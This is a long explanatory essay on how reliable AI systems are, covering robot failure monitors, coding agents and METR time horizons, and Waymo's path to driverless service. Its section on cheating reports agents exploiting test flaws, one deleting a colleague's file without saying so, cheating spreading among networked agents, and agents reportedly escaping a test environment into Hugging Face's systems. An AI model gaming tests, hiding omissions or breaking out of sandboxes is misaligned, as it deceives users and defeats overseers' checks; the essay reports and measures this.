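If all 3,000 cars had been on the road and every assistant had been busy, each car would have received 1.4 minutes of help an hour. The true figure could be much lower if the assistants spent most of their time waiting, or somewhat higher if many of the cars were parked. Senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often the staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

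Remote help works best when the machine can stop safely and wait. A laundry robot with a tangled shirt can do that for ten minutes, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil or a car in the middle of a junction can't.

### Noticing failure as it happens

Retries and remote help both depend on a person or a system detecting that the robot has failed. The retry calculation assumed that the robot detects 90% of its failures. Researchers have built monitors to detect failures, with mixed results.

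Agia's monitor, Sentinel, detects two kinds of trouble, one of which is erratic movement. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The overlapping parts roughly agree when a policy is working well, but not when it keeps switching between going left and going right. Sentinel measures the disagreement, adds it up over the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, which the researchers set using successful runs.

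The other kind of failure is a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress, or puts something in the wrong place. To catch this, Sentinel sends an AI model that can interpret images a video of the run, a description of the task and the time allowed. The model then judges whether the robot is making progress. It took about 14 seconds to reply, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but far too slow for one about to hit something.

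Across simulated and real tasks, Sentinel caught more than 97% of failures. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Showing that a monitor is reliable also takes many trials, because one that catches only 74% of failures would still have a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel is not guaranteed to detect failures, and that it recognises them as they occur rather than predicting them.

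Later tests were less encouraging. *Progress Probes* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared five failure monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. The robot was controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a model trained on images and text and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. With each monitor set to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the best four caught between 64% and 77% of failures. Each of the four raised its alarm, on average, between 53% and 75% of the way through the run, when the robot may already have spilled something.

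In the same study, Sentinel's check for erratic movement did no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the check without the part of Sentinel that analyzes video, and on a different kind of policy from the one Agia had developed it on. Still, the result suggests that a monitor that works well with one robot may need rebuilding for the next.

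Their own monitor uses the numbers that the policy's neural network computes as it runs to estimate how much of the task remains. It raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the pace of successful runs. The method is very fast and needs no examples of failure. On a real robot, it was good at detecting problems with stacking blocks but poor at detecting spilled coffee beans, perhaps because a few stray beans take up so little of the image.

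If a robot notices only 64% to 77% of its failed steps, the 20-step chore from earlier succeeds 93% to 95% of the time, not 98%. These figures are rough because the study counted failed runs, not failed steps, but recovery looks worthwhile even with today's monitors. Late alarms are the bigger worry, because a robot can't retry once the beans are on the floor.

Some researchers are trying to judge movements before the robot makes them. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained one model to detect from camera images when a run is going wrong, and another to predict how the scene will look to the first model after the next few movements. If the first model detects a problem in the predicted scene, the robot can stop, plan again, switch to a safer routine or ask a person for help.

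In one set of simulated tasks, this system gave its warnings a third of the way through failed runs on average, while the next fastest monitor took until about 60% of the way through. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end of the run. A slower monitor was somewhat more accurate, at 81% against 77%, where accuracy is the average of the shares of failed and successful runs classified correctly. Waymo's cars have a related safeguard, a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it.

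False alarms become a bigger problem as robots improve. Suppose a robot succeeds in 99% of its runs, and a monitor catches 75% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the monitor will catch seven or eight of the ten failures and interrupt about 50 runs that were going well. An operator will find nothing wrong for almost seven out of eight alarms. If the robot improves to 99.9%, only about one alarm in 70 will be real, so engineers have to make the monitor more reliable too.

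## How far has AI software crossed the gap?

AI has gone from disputed demonstrations to everyday products fastest in programming. A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results until it judges a task finished. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced one called Devin as "the first AI software engineer", with a video of it doing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, objected that Devin had not done what the customer asked for, and that some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had written. Cognition also reported that Devin resolved about 14% of a sample from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. In January 2025, researchers at Answer.AI reported that they had tried Devin on 20 tasks of their own, with 14 failures, three successes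 and three unclear results.

By late 2026, agents write much of the code at the leading AI laboratories and finish many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a wide range for the acceleration, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

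Coding agents are products, since customers rely on them for real work, but the customers do much of the checking themselves. Weave pays to get its laundry robot unstuck, whereas a coding agent's customer usually has to notice a bad program and then either ask the agent to try again or fix the program by hand. Because customers took on this work, companies could sell coding agents well before the agents were dependable.

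### Why programming went first

Suppose a task takes a programmer *T* hours, an agent gets it right with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the programmer checks everything and redoes the failures, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so the agent saves time whenever *c* is less than *pT*. For an eight-hour task, an agent that succeeds half the time and needs an hour of checking reduces the expected time to five hours. An agent with less than one nine of reliability is therefore worth having, as long as a failure wastes only the time needed to notice it.

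Much of the checking is automatic. Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should, and an agent can run them after every attempt. The test results are also useful for training models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress recently sped up on three measures of AI capabilities, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can verify answers in these fields, so developers can reward a model for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

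Programming has other advantages. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, often with a record of who changed what and why. Developers can run a thousand attempts in parallel and delete the bad ones. When they improve a model, every customer can have the new version the same day.

Retrying helps AI agents less than it would if each attempt were independent. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. METR runs each of its test tasks six times. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Retrying can therefore raise its score on these tasks from about a half to about two-thirds,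 but no further.

This helps users in one respect, because they can learn which kinds of task to hand over. The mixed third is harder to deal with. The same agent with the same instructions may complete one of these tasks one day and fail the next, so a customer can learn little from one successful trial.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed a given share of the time. Task length means how long the task takes a human expert, and the agent is usually several times faster. METR tests each agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The table shows the figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

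| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

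The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so it looks better for ambitious work that somebody will check and perhaps worse for routine work that nobody will. (The uncertainty is large enough that the two could really be level.)

Neither threshold comes close to what the previous section would call reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate *p*:

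*H*(*p*) = *H*(50%) × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8. With that value, the formula gives a horizon of a little over an hour at 90% success and between three and four minutes at 99%.

On this curve, going from one nine of reliability (90%) to two (99%) means accepting tasks a twentieth as long. METR currently estimates that horizons double every 129 days. If the curve keeps its shape and the doubling continues, agents should go from completing a given job 90% of the time to completing it 99% of the time in about 18 months. That is slightly faster than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollections of Tesla imply. The 18-month figure is only an illustration, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a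 few broken tasks could badly distort the result. But METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

The tasks also have full instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most real work involves colleagues, unwritten conventions and changing goals. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, either for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. However, success also falls on longer tasks outside METR's tests. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) found this pattern in ordinary conversations with Claude in November 2025, though Anthropic had Claude itself estimate how long each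 task would take a person and whether it had succeeded.

By the spring of 2026, the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, METR described capabilities as still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

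### Cheating and leaving things out

Cheating has made the measurements harder still. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often exploited flaws in the tests. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. According to Metavert, METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

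Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a weakness of automatic testing because an agent that learns from tests can learn to pass them without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

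OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating rates thus differ by a factor of almost 80 between companies selling agents at the same time, and a customer could not have seen this from a demonstration. The difference also suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they try. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because monitors miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

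Agents that rarely cheat when working alone may cheat more in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see one another's submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others.

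Omissions, such as the failure to report the deleted file in Gray Swan's scenario, are harder to notice. An agent that stops and reports a missing file takes up a minute of its user's time. But if it works around the gap without saying so and delivers something that looks finished, the user has to check everything to find out, and *c* in the earlier calculation may grow until the agent saves no time.

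### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This widely quoted figure suggests that AI software has barely crossed the gap outside programming. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects in the first half of 2025.

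The 95% refers to AI tools made for a particular business task, either custom-built or bought from a vendor. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% therefore includes the 40% that had never looked into one and the 40% that had looked but never run a pilot. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%, which is still high but lower than the 95% in the headlines.

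The report's findings also call for caution because the sample was small and not random, and the researchers judged success by what users and executives told them. The report also couldn't distinguish projects that had not yet paid off from those that never would. General chatbots did much better in the same report, with nearly 40% of organisations deploying them. Employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, so a good deal of useful AI was outside the official projects.

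Later figures are more favourable, though they measure different things. In a survey of large US companies that the Wharton School published in October 2025, about three-quarters of business leaders reported a positive return from generative AI. Many of them had probably approved the spending they were judging, so the figure may well be too high. Anthropic's usage data, which don't rely on such judgements, show companies spreading AI beyond programming. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, office and administrative tasks such as email and scheduling rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of use. Computer and mathematical work, most of it programming, was still far ahead of every other category at 46%.

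### Which of these advantages does a robot have?

Robot software can be copied and updated like other software. Once one robot's policy improves, its maker can send the new version to the whole fleet overnight. Robot policies can also build on language and image models, as VLAs do, so some progress in software reaches robots directly. But copying is less exact for robots than for coding agents, which can run on identical computers, because robot arms differ in wear and calibration and no two kitchens are alike.

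Retries take much more time and labor in robotics than in coding. If a robot takes five minutes to attempt a sandwich and a person takes two to clean up and set out fresh bread, a thousand attempts will occupy one robot for about 117 hours. A coding agent's developers can run a thousand attempts at once and restore the starting conditions without effort. Robots also lack a ready-made equivalent of automatic software tests. Somebody has to decide whether a shirt is well folded, or build a system that can tell from camera images, and the failure monitors described earlier still miss many failures. Robots also have much less recorded physical work to learn from than coding agents have recorded code.

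The biggest difference is that a programmer can inspect code before using it, while a robot's mistake has already happened by the time anyone sees it. Let *D* be the time lost to damage from a failure. The robot saves time only if *c* is less than *pT* − (1 − *p*)*D*. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to put away a cup, and the robot does it correctly 99% of the time but breaks the cup otherwise. If replacing a cup takes 20 minutes of the household's work, breakages lose an average of 12 seconds per cup, which is more than the robot saves even if nobody watches it. Physical chores also tend to be made of short actions like this one, so checking each action can easily take as long as doing it.

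Software agents lose much of their advantage when they act on live systems. Review comes too late once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Programming is relatively safe because programmers usually work on a copy and keep earlier versions. A company that lets an agent send payments or emails has no such protection unless it builds some.

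Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that software developers should borrow from robotics here. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real machine. They apply the same idea to software agents, which train and sit tests in tidy conditions and then work in untidy ones, and they divide the gap into four parts:

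- **Observation.** The agent receives typing errors, irrelevant text or a language that its training neglected.
- **Action.** It has to choose between tools with similar names and overlapping uses.
- **Transition.** A tool that always worked in training now times out or returns half an answer.
- **Reward.** The tests counted only correct answers, but the customer also cares about delay and cost.

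Their main example is an agent that has to fill in a form for another program. Agents often understood a request in Chinese and chose the right tool, but then filled in the form in Chinese when the program accepted only English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. They recommend domain randomisation, a standard remedy in robotics, in which developers vary the training conditions so that real conditions look like just another variation. For a robot, that means changing the lighting or friction in a simulator. For a software agent, it could mean misspelling requests and making tools fail at random.

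The comparison is useful, but the paper is mainly a proposal, and its error rates come from an earlier study of models that are now old. The comparison also leaves out an advantage that software agents have over robots. Developers can often train a coding agent on the same programs, files and tests it will use at work, which closes much of the gap at once. Robot developers have to approximate things like wet cloth and worn gears in a simulator, or collect experience on real machines, only as fast as those machines can move.

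## What did self-driving cars show about the time from demonstration to service?

A self-driving car is a robot, and its path from first demonstration to paid service, which took 33 years, is better dated than any other robot's. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a van that drove itself on roads, and Ernst Dickmanns was doing the same in Munich. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, recalls a 1987 talk that showed Dickmanns's car on a freeway outside Munich.

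In 2007, the US defence research agency DARPA held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town with traffic. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and people began to think such cars might be practical. In 2012, Brooks rode in a Google car onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. Karpathy told Patel that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Google's project became Waymo, which let the public hail cars with nobody at the wheel in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

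| Stage | Year | Years since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives itself on a freeway near Munich | 1987 | |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | 20 |
| Google car takes Brooks onto a freeway and back | 2012 | 5 |
| Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix | 2020 | 8 |
| Anyone can hail a Waymo in more than ten US cities | 2026 | 6 |

A faultless ride thus came six to eight years before a public service, and 12 to 14 years before service in ten cities. One reason is that a single ride is a tiny sample. Suppose a safety driver had to rescue the 2012 car once every 100 miles. It would still have completed a ten-mile ride without help nine times in ten. To match the human standard that Patel gave, one mistake in 400,000 miles, its engineers would have had to cut its failures 4,000-fold, which is about 3.6 nines. At Karpathy's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, that takes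 six to nine years. (The 100 miles is a guess, so the close match with history is partly luck.)

### What companies promised and what insiders expected

Companies predicted much shorter waits. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in a ride service by 2021. In 2018, Waymo and Jaguar announced plans to build up to 20,000 driverless cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day.

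Brin's prediction was only three years off, if service in a few suburbs counts. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and hopes to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Some people who worked on self-driving cars were more cautious than the announcements. In early 2016, Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, began betting at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen bets, because nearly everyone he asked thought 50% was too high. The three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars said that estimate seemed crazy. He lost, and concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from outside the field.

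When he conceded, Christiano guessed that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities in another two and a half years, which meant early 2026. In July 2026, Waymo said that anyone could download its app and ride in more than ten cities, though some of them may not be among the 50 largest. His first forecast was therefore about three years too early, and his second was off by perhaps six months.

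### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was once ahead of Waymo. It was the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged her some distance along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, including this one. General Motors suspended the service within weeks, though Cruise's cars had completed a great many uneventful trips. It disbanded the service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand.

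Tesla instead sells driver assistance that the owner must supervise, and aims to improve it until it needs no supervision. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Waymo called this approach a "false summit", without naming Tesla. Waymo is a competitor, but the metaphor fits the arithmetic above, because a car that needs its owner to intervene once in 1,000 miles feels nearly finished to the owner but is still far from safe without supervision.

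Musk has given many dates for self-driving Teslas. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car. The next month, Musk said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of that year. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver on board or in a chase car right behind. Brooks is a severe critic of the company, but even by a much kinder account, Musk's first three predictions were years too early.

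### Where Waymo stood in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, and by February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulators' data showing about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo also plans to open in London, Tokyo, Singapore and Munich. Dickmanns's car was driving itself in Munich almost 40 years ago.

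Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023. It now drives more than four million miles a week, or about a million every two days.

Growth has been fast but uneven. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. By then they had reached about 400,000. Weekly rides had been doubling every five months until April 2025, but over the next ten months they grew at a rate that would take 15 months to double them.

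Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet much faster, to 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The company took about eight months to go from 3,000 vehicles to 4,000, and would have to add the next 4,000 in ten weeks.

### How safe are the cars?

In 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. The company also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Both counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

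The researchers compare the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with the federal safety regulator against police records from the counties where Waymo operates. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. Waymo's staff did much of this work, but peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

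The researchers raise the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police, and this adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment, and the difference between three and 58 is too large to put down to chance.

The comparison has other limits. Its human drivers include drunk and exhausted people, so it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. It does not adjust for the time of day, and the five areas it covers get almost no snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, and the study counts only crashes, but the failures that caused Waymo the most trouble in 2026 happened on freeways and injured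 nobody.

### The freeway withdrawal

In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections that were closed for construction, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. One passenger wrote that his car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police while he and his girlfriend sat helpless inside. Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, as Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported. (A recall of this kind means a software update, so the cars did not have to go back to a garage.)

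The update improved how the cars recognise construction zones and plan routes around them. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix at the end of July and were due to resume in the Bay Area and Los Angeles within days, according to Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

Waymo probably lost customers because of the pause. By Hubbard's figures, its weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then jumped to the September record once the cars returned to freeways. Waymo had more than two months without freeway passengers to work on this one kind of situation, yet the November incident that led California to bar the cars from freeways came only about 14 weeks after their return.

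### Is a car that asks for help self-driving?

Waymo did not tell Senator Markey how often its remote assistants advise the cars, but its filings with California's regulator contain at least some of that information. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles and about four per 100 rides. But nearly half the miles had no passenger on board, so if stops are equally common on empty trips, a passenger would experience about two per 100 rides.

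Between 90% and 99% of Waymo's rides therefore need no such help, which is between one and two nines. Waymo has had one serious crash in about 90 million miles, or one in 21 million rides of average length. A car that needs help this often can still be very safe because it can usually stop and request help when its confidence is low. Stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now the amount of help needed grows in proportion to the miles driven.

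Relying on human help works badly when one event makes many cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. According to Brooks, the company said it had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller and was now changing the software so that cars would request confirmation less often. The staffing calculation in an earlier section assumed that requests arrive at random, but a blackout triggers many at the same time.

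Waymo relies on other people too. Customer-service agents talk to passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door left open. Brooks argues that all this falls short of the self-driving cars that companies promised. His examples include remote staff telling a car to ignore a missing green light, or to turn left because it can't manage the right turn.

Brooks says "self-driving" originally meant that a car had no driver, either on board or controlling it remotely. Waymo seems to meet that definition, because its assistants do not steer. But a car that waits at a junction until an assistant answers is not managing alone. The dispute matters more for cost than for safety, which the crash figures measure directly. A taxi company needs a driver in every car, whereas Waymo had one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Brooks expects the intervention rate to determine whether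 driverless taxis make money. He now counts services like Waymo's when he scores his own forecasts.

(He contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots that his company Robust AI makes, which have no remote staff. Warehouse workers can take hold of those robots and redirect them, however, so the customer's employees provide the help.)

### Were the sceptics wrong as well?

Anyone who took a perfect ride in 2012 and expected to hail such a car by 2015 was badly wrong. Expanding the service took even longer, and 4,000 vehicles is a tiny share of the cars on American roads. The business may also be far from covering its costs. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. However, the division contains other ventures, and Waymo is spending heavily to expand.

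The people who gave up were also wrong about a good deal. When Ford closed Argo AI in October 2022, Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Waymo's rides then grew 25-fold over two years, starting within seven months of the closure, though he may still be right about profit. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi would serve arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. Waymo already comes so close that whether he was wrong depends on how strictly one reads "driverless" and "arbitrary". Brooks can point out that a Waymo recently would not take him to his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. In mid-2026 he expected the company to reach ten major cities that year, and by October it was in 15 cities of various sizes.

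From 2012 to 2020, the public could ride in almost no self-driving cars, but the cars kept improving, so the missed dates were poor evidence that the technology had failed.

### Would other robots take as long?

A driving error can kill, whereas many robot errors waste only a few minutes. Christiano warns against concluding from self-driving cars that reliability will hold back every use of AI. He argues that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, because it has long easy stretches and rare moments when a mistake is disastrous, and that most jobs are not like that. His example is software engineering, where people can check their work, but the argument also applies to a robot that folds towels.

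Delivery robots that roll along pavements provide a rough test, since they are in effect small self-driving cars whose failures do little damage. Starship, which makes them, had completed 100,000 deliveries by August 2019, more than a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. It had completed about four million by April 2023, according to figures a commenter gathered under Christiano's post. Low speed and low weight seem to have brought a product sooner. But each delivery still involves people, at least three by Brooks's count: someone to load the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over.

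The wait depends heavily on how many nines a robot needs. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at Holson's chores about 52% of the time in late 2025. Reaching 99%, which may be enough for chores where failures do little harm, means cutting failures about 50-fold, or adding 1.7 nines. At Karpathy's pace that would take roughly three to four years, until some time between late 2028 and early 2030. A robot that lifts frail people out of bed would need several more nines and might take as long as the cars did. This estimate uses the pace of one team working on a different machine, and it covers only the chores that the company trained for.

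In most other respects, automating driving was an easier problem than building a general-purpose robot. Manufacturers had already refined steering, brakes and tyres for a century, while robot hands are still experimental. A car's software has to choose little more than a direction and a speed, largely to avoid touching anything, whereas a kitchen robot has to handle nearly everything around it, and each kind of object may need a different grip. Millions of people also drive every day in cars that can carry cameras and record what the driver did, but there is no comparable record of what people's hands do when they cook.

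A robot maker can start with a machine that only packs boxes and add tasks later, much as Waymo began in sunny suburbs with wide roads. But Waymo still prepares each new city before it carries customers there. Its cars typically drive first with a specialist at the wheel, and then empty or with employees as passengers. In Dallas, it took riders from a waiting list for six months before opening to everyone. Waymo can afford this preparation because one city can supply hundreds of thousands of riders, but a company selling home robots can't spend six months preparing for each customer's house.

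## How do robots that learn work, and how often do they succeed in tests?

A robot arm that welds car doors can repeat programmed movements because every door arrives in the same place. Nobody could write such a program for every kitchen, so developers of general-purpose robots train a policy on examples instead. The policy is now usually a vision-language-action model (VLA). Physical Intelligence has published enough about its VLAs to make them a good case study, though most of the figures come from the company's own tests.

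### From camera image to movement

In April 2026, the company announced a VLA called π0.7. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it turns an instruction into movement:

1. The robot takes pictures with up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and measures the positions of its joints. The model can also use frames from the previous few seconds.
2. A person gives an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", and a planning model turns it into a small next step, such as "open the fridge door".
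3. A vision-language model converts the pictures and words into numbers that describe the scene and the task. Google had already trained this part on images and text, so it could recognise a fridge before it received any robot data.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses those numbers to plan the next 50 positions of the arms and grippers, which cover one second on most of the company's robots.
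5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements, then plans again from new pictures.

The robot therefore observes its surroundings again two or three times a second. It keeps following its old plan while the model computes a new one, which takes between 38 and 127 thousandths of a second on an H100 chip.

The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement in five passes. To train it, developers blend a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω*:

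*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

Here *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement. This method, called flow matching, helps when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the people in the recordings reached around a mug on the left and half on the right, a policy that averaged their movements would hit the mug, while one that starts from random noise can go around one side.

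π0.7 can also use pictures as instructions. Another model draws how the scene should look a few seconds later, which takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, and the action expert aims for that. This made the difference when the researchers asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, after training it only on the opposite task.

The training recordings include notes on speed, mistakes and quality, which people score from 1 to 5. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. These notes let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them. Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts by training models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their recordings. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with the notes, but adding them without the notes could make the robot worse.

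### Learning by copying, then by practice

Most of this training is imitation. From recordings of people teleoperating robots, the policy learns to produce similar movements when it sees similar pictures.

The weakness of imitation is that small errors build up. Suppose the robot's gripper drifts a centimetre to the side of a cup. The skilled people in the recordings rarely put the gripper there, so the policy has few examples of what to do next. Its next movement is likely to be worse, which takes the robot even further from anything in the recordings.

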